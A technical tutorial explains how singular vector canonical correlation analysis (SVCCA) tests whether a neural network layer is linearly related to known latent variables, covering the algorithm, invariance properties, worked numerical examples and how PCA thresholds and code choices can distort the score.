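# Using SVCCA to test whether a learned representation is linearly related to known latent variables

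## What does it mean for a representation to be linearly related to the true latent variables?

Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) compares two sets of measurements taken on the same examples. It looks for weighted sums of the variables in one set that correlate strongly with weighted sums of the variables in the other. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to compare the layers of neural networks. It can also compare a layer with the variables that generated the network's data, if their values are known. This tests the hypothesis that a linear transformation can extract those variables from the network's internal activity.

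### Latents, observations and representations

For example, a program might draw pictures of a ball, choosing a horizontal position p and a brightness s at random for each picture and then rendering an image of a few thousand pixels. The latent variables, or factors, are the quantities that generated the data, here z = (p, s). The image is the observation x = g(z), where g is the rendering function. A neural network f receives only the image, and one of its layers produces a vector of activations h = f(x), the representation. In general, z has d entries and h has m, one per neuron. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) describes the problem in the same two steps, generation and then encoding.

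The pixels are a very nonlinear function of p, since moving the ball by its own width darkens one patch of the image and brightens another. If h is linear in p, the network has probably undone much of g.

Checking this requires the ground truth, meaning the true value of z for every example. Synthetic data are the cleanest source. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, built a set of rendered images called 3DIdent for this purpose. Ten numbers determine each image, and *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021) lists them: three for the object's position, three for its rotation, two for the hues of the object and ground, and two for the position and hue of a spotlight. Simulated latents can also change over time. Jung and Johansson (2022), in *Efficient learning of nonlinear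 prediction models with time-series privileged information*, simulated a linear system with two latents and drew each state as a 28×28 image of a clock-like figure whose two hands encode the latent values in their angle, size and fill.

For photographs and recordings, people or instruments have to add the values of the latent variables afterwards, and these cover only the variables that someone chose to record. Zimmermann and colleagues call the true factors of natural images inaccessible, so they used rendered images instead.

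Even with a simulator, the list of latents depends on how one chooses to describe the system. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit with a resistor, which one can describe by temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. Resistance depends on temperature, and V = IR, so the four variables have only two degrees of freedom, and the shorter list (T, I) is just as valid. Linearity in the latents is always relative to the chosen list and its coordinates. For example, a layer that holds the cosine and sine of an object's orientation θ is linear in (cos θ, sin θ) but not in θ.

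### Variance, correlation, regression and PCA

The variance of a variable is its average squared distance from its mean, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The Pearson correlation of two variables is their covariance (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1 and equals −1 or 1 only when one variable is a straight-line function of the other. It measures only the linear part of a relation, so if p varies symmetrically around zero, the correlation between p and p² is 0 even though p determines p².

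Linear regression predicts a variable y as a weighted sum of other variables plus a constant, with the weights that minimise the squared error. The usual measure of its success is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of y from its mean),

the share of y's variance that the prediction accounts for. With a single predictor x, R² on the data used for the fit equals the squared correlation, which Hotelling (1936), in *Relations Between Two Sets of Variates*, described as the fraction of the variance of y attributable to x. Held-out R² applies the same formula to examples that played no part in the fit. A regression that predicts a known variable from a frozen representation is called a linear probe.

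Principal component analysis (PCA) re-expresses a dataset along new, perpendicular axes. The first axis points in the direction of greatest variance, and each later axis points in the direction of greatest remaining variance. Keeping only the first few axes gives a smaller dataset that often retains most of the variance.

### Two directions of linear relation

"Linearly related" can mean either of two equations:

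- h = Az + b: the representation is a linear function of the latents.
- z = Bh + c: the latents are a linear function of the representation.

Here A and B are matrices, and b and c are constant vectors. (A linear map plus a constant is strictly an affine map, but it is commonly called linear.) If the first equation holds, each neuron's activity is just a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant. If the second holds, each latent can be computed as a weighted sum of the neurons' activities plus a constant, even if the layer also contains other information.

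When A is square and invertible, the two equations are equivalent, with B = A⁻¹ and c = −A⁻¹b. Most layers have many more neurons than z has entries, but the first equation still implies the second if the columns of A are linearly independent, because B = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ then undoes A, giving z = B(h − b). Jung and Johansson impose this condition on the representation in their main theorem, where B denotes the matrix called A here. Without this condition, h can lose information about z. For example, if every neuron responds only to the ball's position, h = Az + b still holds exactly, but the column of A for brightness is all zeros, so s cannot be recovered from h.

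The latents z can also be a linear function of the layer h when h is not a linear function of z. Suppose a layer has three neurons, h = (p + s, p − s, p²). Half the sum of the first two gives p and half their difference gives s, so z = Bh holds exactly. But no choice of A and b in h = Az + b produces the third neuron. If p and s are independent and p is symmetric around zero, predicting z from h by linear regression gives an R² of 1 for both latents, while predicting h from z gives 1, 1 and 0 for the three neurons. In a layer of several hundred neurons, additional functions like the third neuron's (squares, products, responses to particular edges or textures) may account for most of the activity.

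SVCCA treats its two datasets alike, but when one has fewer dimensions, a perfect score may establish a linear relation in only one direction. SVCCA averages correlations over as many pairs of weighted sums as the dataset with fewer dimensions allows. With two latents and three hundred neurons, there are at most two pairs, so the extra dimensions in h do not lower the average. If both correlations equal 1, then z = Bh + c, but h = Az + b may not hold.

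### Three degrees of recovery

Joshi and colleagues distinguish three standard answers to how much of z a network has recovered if its representation h matches z only after some transformation. These answers are defined for the case where h and z have the same number of entries.

| Degree of recovery | Ball, z = (p, s) | Circuit, z = (T, R, I, V) |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent up to order and scale | (−3s, 2p) | (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) |
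| All latents up to an invertible linear mix | (p + s, p − s) | A(T, R, I, V)ᵀ |
| Each latent up to its own nonlinear curve | (p³, tanh s) | (tanh T, R³, ∛I, sinh V) |

Recovery up to order and scale is the strictest of the three because it is a special case of the other two. Neither of those is a special case of the other, since a linear map can mix the latents but keeps straight lines straight, while applying a separate nonlinear function to each latent keeps them unmixed but can bend straight lines.

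SVCCA tests whether a representation recovers the true latents, p and s, up to an invertible linear transformation. Its correlation step gives perfect correlations for both (−3s, 2p) and (p + s, p − s). For (p³, tanh s), the correlations are below 1, but perhaps only slightly. If p is uniform between −1 and 1, its correlation with p³ is about 0.92, so a mildly nonlinear relationship can easily be mistaken for a noisy linear one.

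Whether a linear mix of the true latents is good enough depends on how the representation will be used. Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues (2020), in *ICE-BeeM*, define weak identifiability as a guarantee of recovering the latents up to a linear map plus a constant, and strong identifiability as a guarantee up to order, scale and shift. They argue that the weak form may suffice for a classifier on top of the representation, since flat boundaries between classes stay flat under a linear map. It does not suffice for a causal discovery method that tests whether the recovered latents are statistically independent of the observations. Those independences hold only for the true latents, so the method fails altogether if the learner has rotated them.

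An experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues shows that a representation can be linearly related to the true latents even when its individual coordinates match them poorly. They drew ten latents uniformly from a box, passed them through a random but invertible neural network to produce observations, and trained an encoder by contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of related inputs together and pushes unrelated ones apart. In one configuration, a linear regression between true and recovered latents reached an R² of 99.60%. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each latent with a single coordinate of the representation and averages the absolute correlations, was only 58.26%. The encoder had recovered nearly all the information about the latents, but its axes were not aligned with the true ones. Zimmermann and colleagues attribute this to the normal distribution assumed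 by the training objective. That distribution is the same in every direction, so in an unbounded space nothing tied the encoder's axes to the true ones. A linear test would score this encoder about as highly as one with a separate neuron for each latent.

### Why matching neurons to latents one at a time fails

The most obvious way to look for z in h, correlating every neuron with every latent, works when each latent has its own neuron but fails when neurons mix latents. Let p and s be independent with equal variance, and let h = (p + s, p − s). Every correlation between a neuron and a latent then has absolute value 1/√2, about 0.71, so each neuron accounts for half the variance of either latent, while the two neurons together determine both latents exactly. The problem grows with the number of latents. If an orthogonal matrix mixes sixteen such latents over sixteen neurons with weights of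 ±1/4, every correlation has absolute value 0.25, and the best neuron for any latent accounts for about 6% of its variance. Someone looking only at these correlations would conclude that the layer held almost nothing of interest, even though a linear regression on all sixteen neurons would recover every latent exactly.

There is evidence that trained networks spread information this way. Raghu and colleagues represent a neuron as the vector of its outputs over a dataset, and a layer as the subspace spanned by those vectors, so the individual neurons are only one possible choice of axes. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and used SVCCA to find the directions that two separately trained networks shared. Projecting a layer of 512 neurons onto its top 25 directions preserved nearly all the accuracy. When they kept the top 20 directions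 and also restricted the layer to the 100 neurons most important to those directions, accuracy fell below that of the 20 directions alone. They inferred that each direction extends over five or more neurons on average. This inference is indirect because it relies on accuracy in one layer, but a companion article is consistent with it. In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA*, Raghu (2017) plotted the two most active neurons from each of two networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found no clear correspondence between them, although the leading SVCCA directions of the same networks were nearly identical.

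A latent variable is not always spread across many units. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) examined a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses its input into a probabilistic code) with a 420-dimensional representation and known generative factors. Some factors correlated almost perfectly with a single unit. A linear test also covers this case, because a weighted sum can put all its weight on one unit.

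A linear test only partly captures information that is spread nonlinearly across coordinates. Joshi and colleagues constructed codes in which several coordinates determine each latent together but not individually, for instance its sine and cosine. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per latent to about 0.65 with ten, even though the coordinates together still determined every latent. A weighted sum of sine and cosine can approximate the angle over a limited range but cannot reproduce it exactly.

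### From Hotelling to known latents

Long before neural networks, Hotelling studied how to compare two sets of variables, such as mental test scores and physical measurements of the same people. He wanted relations between the sets that would stay the same under any invertible linear transformation of either set. For example, the relation between body measurements and test scores should be the same whether the body measurements are shoulder height and the distance from shoulder to crown, or shoulder height and full stature. His method finds a weighted sum of the variables in each set so that the two sums are as correlated as possible, then removes the influence of that pair and repeats. He called the sums canonical variates and the correlations between them canonical correlations, and the method is now called canonical correlation analysis (CCA).

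Raghu and colleagues applied a PCA-like reduction before CCA to remove low-variance directions, which in neural networks are mostly noise. They compared layers across training runs, architectures and stages of training. In one experiment, they also compared the layers of an image classifier with its logits, the raw output scores for individual classes. Similarity to the fire-truck logit rose earlier in the network than similarity to the logits for four dog breeds. Each logit is a single named quantity, although it is still one of the network's own outputs.

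Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, used the mean canonical correlation as a proxy for whether a linear transformation relates two networks' representations. Other papers compared a learned representation with the true one instead. *Score Matched Neural Exponential Families for Likelihood-Free Inference* (2020) describes a "weak MCC", which uses CCA to estimate the linear map between a learned embedding and the correct one before correlating them coordinate by coordinate. Jung and Johansson applied SVCCA to their clock images. Their theorem required recovering the latents only up to a linear transformation, so they needed a measure unaffected by such transformations. Two of their methods trained on the intermediate images of each sequence as well as the first. These methods produced representations with higher mean SVCCA correlations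 to the true latents than a network trained only on first images, and they also predicted the outcome more accurately.

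## How does SVCCA turn two datasets into a score?

SVCCA takes two tables of numbers, each with n rows, one per example. In a test against ground truth, the first table, H, holds the layer's activations in m columns, one per neuron. The second table, Z, holds the true latents in d columns. Each row must refer to the same example in both tables, but the order of the rows does not matter.

### The algorithm

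1. Centre both tables by subtracting each column's mean. This removes the constants b and c from the linear relations, so that only the matrices matter.
2. Take the singular value decomposition (SVD) of each table. For the layer, H = USVᵀ, where the columns of U and of V are perpendicular and have length 1, and S is a diagonal matrix of singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. The columns of V are the principal axes of PCA, the rows of US are the examples' coordinates along those axes, and the variance along axis i is sᵢ²/(n − 1).
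3. Keep the first k axes, where k is the smallest number that reaches the variance threshold, usually 99%. The reduced table is H′ = UₖSₖ. The same step reduces Z to a table Z′ with l columns.
4. Whiten each reduced table, meaning transform it so that its columns have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another. If C_H = H′ᵀH′/(n − 1) is the covariance matrix of H′, the whitened table is H̃ = H′C_H^(−1/2). Z̃ is the same for the latents.
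5. Compute the whitened cross-covariance M = H̃ᵀZ̃/(n − 1), a matrix with k rows and l columns, and take its SVD, M = P diag(ρ₁, …, ρᵣ)Qᵀ, where r is the smaller of k and l. The singular values ρ₁ ≥ … ≥ ρᵣ are the canonical correlations.
6. Average them. The SVCCA score is (ρ₁ + … + ρᵣ)/r.

Step 5 solves Hotelling's problem of finding the most correlated weighted sums. For weights a on the columns of H′ and b on the columns of Z′, the correlation of the two sums is

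aᵀC_HZ b / √(aᵀC_H a · bᵀC_Z b),

where C_HZ is the covariance between the two tables. Substituting u = C_H^(1/2)a and v = C_Z^(1/2)b turns this into uᵀMv divided by the lengths of u and v. The largest possible value of that expression is the largest singular value of M, and the first columns of P and Q attain it. The next singular value is the best correlation available to sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, call M the coherence matrix. They note that practitioners prefer this route to the older eigenvalue equation, which returns the squares of the correlations.

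PCA leaves the columns of H′ uncorrelated, so whitening only divides each one by its standard deviation, which gives H̃ = √(n − 1)·Uₖ. If W holds the corresponding singular vectors of Z, then M = UₖᵀWₗ. The variances in S therefore determine which axes step 3 keeps but have no effect afterwards. The correlation step treats an axis with half the layer's variance the same as one with 1% of it.

Geometrically, the layer's neurons span one subspace of an n-dimensional space, with one dimension per example, and the latents span another. Karakasis and Saad explain that the canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between these subspaces, which Hotelling had shown in 1936. A correlation of 1 means an angle of zero, so the two subspaces share a direction. If all d canonical correlations equal 1, the layer's subspace contains the latents' subspace, so some weighted sum of neurons reproduces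 each latent exactly.

Published descriptions and code differ in ways that can change the score:

- **The threshold.** The appendix by Raghu and colleagues adds up the singular values themselves, although variance is proportional to their squares. With singular values of 10 and 1, the first axis has 99.0% of the variance but only 91% of the sum of singular values, so a 99% threshold keeps one axis under the first rule and two under the second.
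- **The divisor.** Raghu and colleagues divide by the size of the smaller layer, without specifying whether they mean before or after PCA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) averages over the canonical correlations of the reduced data, as in step 6. The two readings agree in a test on latents as long as PCA drops none of the latents' dimensions and the layer keeps at least d.
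- **The average in the code.** Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) is the code repository for the method. According to its tutorial, which notebook.community's *Introduction* reproduces, the function's built-in mean covers only the largest correlations, up to 98% of their total. Suppose a layer contains one latent perfectly and has a correlation of 0.01 with the other. The plain mean is about 0.5, but the first correlation makes up 99% of the total, so the built-in mean is 1.

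The last of these is the most dangerous for a test against ground truth, because it can completely hide a missing latent. Averaging the returned correlations directly is the safe choice.

### Why CCA ignores invertible linear maps

Replacing the layer H with HA, where A is any invertible matrix, does not change the best correlation with the latents. The new neurons are weighted sums of the old ones, and because A is invertible, the old neurons are also weighted sums of the new ones. Any weighted sum of neurons in one layer can therefore be written as a weighted sum of neurons in the other.

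The matrix version of the proof shows what whitening contributes. Write C for the covariance matrix of H. The covariance matrix of HA is AᵀCA, and its covariance with Z is AᵀC_HZ. The new whitened cross-covariance is therefore

M′ = (AᵀCA)^(−1/2) AᵀC_HZ C_Z^(−1/2) = OM, with O = (AᵀCA)^(−1/2) AᵀC^(1/2).

Multiplying out gives OOᵀ = (AᵀCA)^(−1/2)(AᵀCA)(AᵀCA)^(−1/2) = I, so O is orthogonal. Whitening has therefore removed all the stretching and shearing in A, leaving only a rotation or reflection. This doesn't change the singular values computed in step 5, so M′ and M have the same canonical correlations. The same argument works for the latents. The tutorial in Google's repository checks this numerically with 100 simulated neurons and 2,000 examples. After the activations are multiplied by a random 100 × 100 matrix, the mean canonical correlation between the old and new activations is 1.0000.

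This proof covers only CCA (steps 4 to 6). PCA depends on scale, since multiplying a neuron's output by 1,000 can push other directions below the variance threshold. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes SVCCA as invariant only if PCA keeps the same subspace before and after the map. Raghu and colleagues saw this effect in their own networks when they compared a batch normalisation layer with the layer before it. Batch normalisation only rescales and shifts its input, so CCA alone would score the two layers as identical. The SVCCA score was slightly below 1 because the rescaling had changed which directions made up 99% of the variance.

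Researchers disagree about whether a comparison of two networks should have this invariance. Raghu and colleagues argue that it should, because if a fully connected layer follows, its weights can absorb A⁻¹ and leave the network's output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues reply that training by gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of directions, and that separately trained networks develop similar large principal components. An invariant measure ignores the size of components, so it gives the same score to two networks that match only in their large components as to two that match only in their small ones. This objection has less force when the comparison is with known latents. The hypothesis is then that some linear map connects h and z, so a suitable test should give the same answer for any such map.

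### An example with two neurons

Let z₁, z₂ and a noise term e be independent with variance 1, and let a layer have two neurons:

h₁ = z₁ + z₂
h₂ = z₁ − z₂ + √2·e

The first neuron has variance 1 + 1 = 2 and the second has variance 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Their covariance is 1 − 1 = 0, so they are uncorrelated, and whitening only divides them by √2 and 2. The latents are white already. Each neuron has covariance 1 with z₁, while with z₂ the covariances are 1 and −1. The whitened cross-covariance is therefore

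M = [ 1/√2, 1/√2 ; 1/2, −1/2 ],

with one row per neuron and one column per latent. Its rows are perpendicular, so the singular values are just their lengths: √(1/2 + 1/2) = 1 and √(1/4 + 1/4) = 1/√2, or about 0.71. The SVCCA score is (1 + 0.71)/2 ≈ 0.85, and the mean of the squared correlations is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. (PCA changes nothing here at a threshold of 99%, since the neurons have a third and two thirds of the variance.)

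The first canonical pair consists of h₁ and (z₁ + z₂)/√2, which are the same variable apart from scale. The second consists of h₂ and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Half of the variance of h₂ is noise, so the squared correlation for this pair is 0.5. The angles between the two subspaces are therefore 0° and 45°.

A second layer made from the same neurons shows the invariance at work. Let g₁ = h₁ + h₂ = 2z₁ + √2·e and g₂ = h₁ − h₂ = 2z₂ − √2·e. The individual correlations now look quite different:

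| Neuron | Correlation with z₁ | Correlation with z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| h₂ | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| g₁ | 0.82 | 0 |
| g₂ | 0 | 0.82 |

The canonical correlations for the second layer are still 1 and 0.71, although the layer would look better if we matched neurons to latents one at a time, because each latent seems to have its own neuron. The noise in g₁ and g₂ has opposite signs, so adding the two neurons cancels it and gives z₁ + z₂ exactly, which neither neuron does alone.

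### The score as a regression

The mean squared canonical correlation equals the average R² from an ordinary linear regression that predicts the whitened latents from the layer's activations.

Call the whitened latents w₁, …, w_d, and assume that the layer keeps at least d dimensions after PCA. Regressing wⱼ on the layer's retained components gives the same predictions as regressing it on their whitened versions, because each set is an invertible linear function of the other. The whitened components are uncorrelated with one another, so each accounts for its own part of the variance of wⱼ, and R² is the sum of the squared correlations:

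R²ⱼ = M₁ⱼ² + M₂ⱼ² + … + Mₖⱼ².

Adding this up over all the latents gives the sum of all squared entries of M. For any matrix, that sum equals the sum of the squared singular values, because both are equal to the trace of MᵀM. Dividing by d gives

(R²₁ + … + R²_d)/d = (ρ₁² + … + ρ_d²)/d.

Kornblith and colleagues derive the same identity using a different matrix factorisation. In the two-neuron example, the columns of M give 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75 for each latent, which equals the mean square.

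So the correlation step of SVCCA is a linear probe in another form, apart from two differences in how it summarises the result. First, it averages the correlations without squaring them, which makes moderate relations look stronger than R² would. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey, lists the mean and the mean square as the standard choices for comparing networks, and gives the mean square's older name, Yanai's generalized coefficient of determination. Since each correlation lies between 0 and 1, the mean square lies between the square of the mean and the mean itself. An SVCCA score of 0.9 therefore implies an average R² between 0.81 and 0.90, and a score of 0.5 implies one between 0.25 and 0.50.

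The other difference is that the identity concerns whitened latents. If the true latents are uncorrelated, whitening only rescales them, and each R² is the same as for the original variable. If they are correlated, the R² values for the original and whitened latents can differ greatly. Suppose z₁ and z₂ have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and a layer contains only their sum. A linear regression on the layer predicts each latent with an R² of 0.95. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so the SVCCA score and the mean square are both 0.5. The difference z₁ − z₂ has only 5% of the total variance of the latents, but whitening gives it the same weight as the sum. The layer therefore predicts both latents well, even though the canonical correlation of 0 shows that it has no linear information about their difference.

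The identity also shows exactly why a perfect score may establish a linear relation in only one direction. Regressing the whitened layer on the latents gives the same total, ρ₁² + … + ρ_d², but the average is now over the layer's k retained components. With two latents and fifty retained components, that average cannot exceed 2/50, or 4%, even when the SVCCA score is 1.

### The experiments of 2017

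Raghu and colleagues demonstrated the method on a toy regression task. They trained two networks with one input, four hidden layers of 200 neurons and four outputs, each trained to reproduce a simple function of the input. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. The most active neurons in the last hidden layer looked different in the two networks when plotted over the dataset, but the leading SVCCA directions looked almost identical, up to a change of sign. When they projected that layer of one network onto its 30 leading directions, the output still looked very similar to the original. Both comparisons are visual, but they show that SVCCA can find shared directions when two networks have learned the same functions and encoded them in different neurons.

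In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 25 SVCCA directions performed nearly as well as a full layer of 512 neurons, without any retraining. Baselines that kept random neurons or the most active ones needed far more than 25 neurons to do as well. A reviewer for NeurIPS 2017, where the paper was published, found it unclear why the experiment needed CCA on two networks when PCA on one might have been enough, and asked for PCA as a baseline. The published figure compares SVCCA only with sets of neurons. It is good evidence that a few directions carry most of the information the classifier uses, but it doesn't show how much the correlation step contributed to finding them.

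They also used the score to follow training by comparing each layer at several stages with every layer of the finished network. In both a convolutional and a residual network, layers near the input reached their final form first. This suggested a training scheme called Freeze Training, which saves computation by stopping updates to the lower layers one after another. The same reviewer wondered whether the pattern was general or came from the small number of parameters in the early layers of convolutional networks. An appendix to the paper reports a similar pattern in a recurrent language model.

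Later work was less favourable to SVCCA as a way of comparing networks. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different starting weights, then checked whether each layer in one copy was most similar to the layer in the same position in another. With a 99% threshold, SVCCA identified the right layer 9.9% of the time using the average of the correlations and 15.1% using the average of their squares, and no other threshold revealed the layer structure. On Transformer encoders, the success rate with the plain average was between 76% and 90%, depending on where in each sublayer they read the activations. These results come from comparing two learned layers with hundreds of dimensions each, so they do not apply directly to comparing a layer with a handful of known variables.

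The 2017 paper comes closest to a ground-truth test when it compares the layers of a residual network trained on ImageNet with the network's logits for fire trucks and four dog breeds. The breeds formed two similar pairs, one of terriers and one of husky-like dogs, and the similarity curves within each pair nearly coincided throughout the network. Raghu and colleagues took this as a sign that the measure reflects the meaning of the classes. When one side is a single logit, CCA returns one correlation, and its square is the R² from regressing that logit on the layer.

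The size of convolutional layers was an obstacle, since a layer with 64 channels on a 56 × 56 grid has about 200,000 neurons and its covariance matrix would have 40 billion entries. Raghu and colleagues first applied a discrete Fourier transform to each channel. The transform is the complex-number equivalent of a rotation, so it leaves the canonical correlations unchanged. It also makes the covariance matrix block-diagonal, which in this case would reduce the problem to 3,136 blocks of 64 × 64. The method is exact only if the dataset contains every shifted copy of every image and the layers wrap around at the image's edges. For one channel of an ImageNet network, they found that the transformed covariance was close to diagonal even without the shifted copies.

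Each logit is a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer plus a constant, although Google's repository describes it as a "ground truth output vector". The logit's correlation with that layer is therefore 1 by construction, whether or not the network classifies images correctly. The curves are informative only in how early they rise. A simulator's latents come from outside the network, so no layer has to be linearly related to them.

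## Why is PCA applied first, and what does the variance threshold change?

Whitening gives a direction with a millionth of a layer's variance as much weight as the dominant one. Applying PCA first removes the directions with the least variance. The variance threshold sets how many PCA removes. If a latent accounts for little of the layer's variance, the threshold alone can determine whether the score is high or low.

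### What goes wrong without PCA

The more directions a layer has, the better some weighted sum of them will fit any given variable by chance. The notebook.community tutorial shows how much PCA can help by comparing the second hidden layers of two networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using 500 neurons per layer and 10,000 images. The mean canonical correlation is 0.41 between the full layers and 0.19 between two tables of random numbers of the same size. When PCA first reduces each layer and random table to 20 dimensions, the mean is 0.73 for the layers and 0.04 for the random tables.

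The networks' score rises because most of the 500 pairs of directions match poorly and pull the average down. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, studied this effect with artificial data in which two networks shared some dimensions and differed in the rest. As the share of noise dimensions grew, the plain mean increasingly underestimated what the networks had in common. SVCCA did better, but not as well as their own method, projection weighting, which gives more weight to canonical pairs that account for more of the original activations.

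A test against known latents doesn't have this problem. The number of latents limits the number of pairs, so extra directions in the layer can only raise the score. The main statistical reason for PCA in such a test is therefore to limit chance fits. Projection weighting can't replace PCA here, because it still fits all 500 directions. In the MNIST tutorial, the projection-weighted score is 0.72 for the networks but still 0.19 for the random tables.

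Applying PCA first also helps numerically, because whitening magnifies errors in directions with little variance. Suppose two neurons are almost copies of each other, h₁ = z₁ and h₂ = z₁ + 0.001·e, where z₁ and e have variance 1. Their difference has a standard deviation of 0.001, so CCA has to multiply it by 1,000 to give it unit variance. A measurement error of 0.001 in either neuron, which is negligible next to z₁, then becomes as large as e. Kornblith and colleagues describe CCA as sensitive to perturbation when the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, is large. If a neuron never activates, its variance is zero and the covariance matrix has no inverse.

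Kornblith and colleagues prove that when layers have at least as many neurons as there are examples, any similarity measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same result for every full-rank layer, whatever it has learned. If the layer is compared with known latents, that result is a perfect score, because some weighted sum of the neurons fits any list of values exactly.

Ridge regularisation is a gentler alternative to PCA. It adds a constant κ to the variance of every direction before inverting the covariance matrix. In the sum of squared correlations, a direction with variance λ then has weight λ/(λ + κ), so directions with variance far above κ keep nearly all their weight and those far below it lose most of theirs. Kornblith and colleagues decided against this for comparing networks because choosing κ by cross-validation takes a lot of computation, the resulting estimate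 depends on the sample size, and the regularised values are no longer correlations. With known latents, at least, a natural way to choose κ is to measure how well the layer predicts them on new examples.

### Counting the directions that matter

In their appendix, Raghu and colleagues give another reason to apply PCA first: CCA does not show how many directions of a layer matter. They imagine a 50-dimensional subspace A and two 200-dimensional subspaces, B and C. B and C each have 50 dimensions that align perfectly with A. The other 150 are noise in B but useful in C. CCA finds 50 perfect correlations with A in both cases, although A captures everything of value in B and only a quarter of what is in C. PCA can separate the two cases by the number of directions required to reach 99% of the variance. If the noise in B is small, that number is about 50 for B and up to 200 for C.

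The cases differ in how many dimensions PCA keeps, but not in their score. After PCA, A still has 50 perfect correlations with each of the others, and the average correlation over the smaller subspace is still 1. The example also assumes that noise has low variance, since PCA would keep all 150 noise dimensions of B if their variance were high.

If A is a set of 50 latents, B and C should both score 1, because both layers contain every latent. The number of retained components is worth reporting next to the score, because it indicates how much activity the layer has besides the latents.

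### Variance or singular values?

The main text of the 2017 paper sets its 99% threshold on the variance, but its appendix sums the singular values without squaring them, which is a much stricter rule. Suppose the singular values of a 500-neuron layer fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Keeping 99% of the variance then takes only 54 components, but reaching 99% of the sum of singular values takes 468.

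The released code does not show which rule was used in the original SVCCA experiments. According to the README of Google's repository, the main script computes CCA, and SVCCA appears as an example in the tutorials. The MNIST tutorial divides the sum of the first 20 singular values by the sum of all the singular values and prints the result, 0.51, as the fraction of variance explained. The true fraction must be higher, because variance is proportional to the squared singular values, and squaring gives the large ones more weight. The tutorial then keeps 20 dimensions without applying a percentage threshold in the PCA step. Kornblith and colleagues define their cutoff by cumulative variance, so "SVCCA at 99%" may refer to different cutoffs in different papers.

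### An example with three neurons

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent latents with variance 1, and let a layer have three neurons:

h₁ = 10·z₁
h₂ = 0.5·z₂
h₃ = independent noise with a standard deviation of 2

Both latents are exact linear functions of this layer, so the right score is 1. The neurons are uncorrelated, so each one is its own principal component. The variances of h₁, h₂ and the noise are 100, 0.25 and 4, or 95.9%, 0.2% and 3.8% of the total. Their singular values are in the ratio 10 : 0.5 : 2, or 80%, 4% and 16% of the sum. PCA therefore ranks h₁ first, the noise second and h₂ last.

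| Rule | Components kept | Correlations | Mean over retained pairs | Mean over both latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of variance | h₁ | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 99% of variance | h₁, h₃ | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 99% of singular values | h₁, h₃, h₂ | 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If we average over the retained pairs, the same layer scores 1.0, 0.5 or 1.0. The 1.0 in the last row is correct, but the 1.0 in the first row is misleading because PCA has discarded z₂ and the average covers only z₁. Someone who saw only the score could not tell these two cases apart.

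Dividing by the number of latents, with each missing correlation counted as zero, removes this problem. It also guarantees that the score never falls as PCA keeps more components. Each extra component adds a row to the whitened cross-covariance M, which cannot lower any of M's singular values, so their average over a fixed number of latents cannot fall either. If the divisor is the number of retained pairs, the average can fall, as it does here between the 95% and 99% variance rules.

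The 99% singular-value rule gives the right answer in this example only because it keeps every component. In a wide layer, it would also keep hundreds of noise directions, which can fit the latents by chance. It is therefore better to report the score for a range of thresholds, from those that keep a few components to those that keep nearly the whole layer. If the score is high with only a few components, the latents account for much of the layer's activity. If it rises only when nearly all components are included, either a latent has very low variance, like z₂ here, or the extra components are fitting noise. Testing on new examples can distinguish these two cases.

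### What truncation does to invariance

The PCA step removes SVCCA's invariance to general linear maps, but SVCCA is still invariant to rotations. If H = USVᵀ and O is a rotation, then HO = US(OᵀV)ᵀ, which has the same U and the same singular values. The threshold therefore keeps the same number of components, and the reduced table US is identical. Multiplying the whole layer by one constant doesn't change the SVCCA result either, because each component's share of the variance stays the same.

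Rescaling a single neuron can greatly change the score, even though the layer still has the same linear information about the latents. If we multiply h₂ by 20 in the example above, its variance becomes 100, the 99% variance rule keeps all three neurons, and the score rises from 0.5 to 1.0. If we instead multiply the noise neuron h₃ by 100, it accounts for 99.7% of the variance, PCA keeps only that neuron, and the score falls to 0.

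Dividing each neuron by its standard deviation before PCA solves this particular problem, but PCA can still discard a latent that the neurons encode linearly. For example, the neurons z₁ + 0.05·z₂ and z₁ − 0.05·z₂ already have equal variance, so standardising them doesn't change which components PCA keeps. The principal components are their sum, which contains only z₁, and their difference, which contains only z₂. The difference holds 0.25% of the variance, so a 99% threshold discards z₂. Standardising also gives a neuron that is silent apart from slight noise as much weight as any other.

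### Preparing the latents

Truncating the latents as well as the layer makes the result depend on the latents' units. Suppose a ball's position is uniform between 0 and 200 pixels and its brightness is uniform between 0 and 1. Their variances are about 3,333 and 0.083, so brightness accounts for 0.0025% of the total and any usual threshold removes it. The test then covers only position, so a layer with no information about brightness can get a perfect score. Measuring position as a fraction of the image's width would avoid this, even though the images and the network would stay the same.

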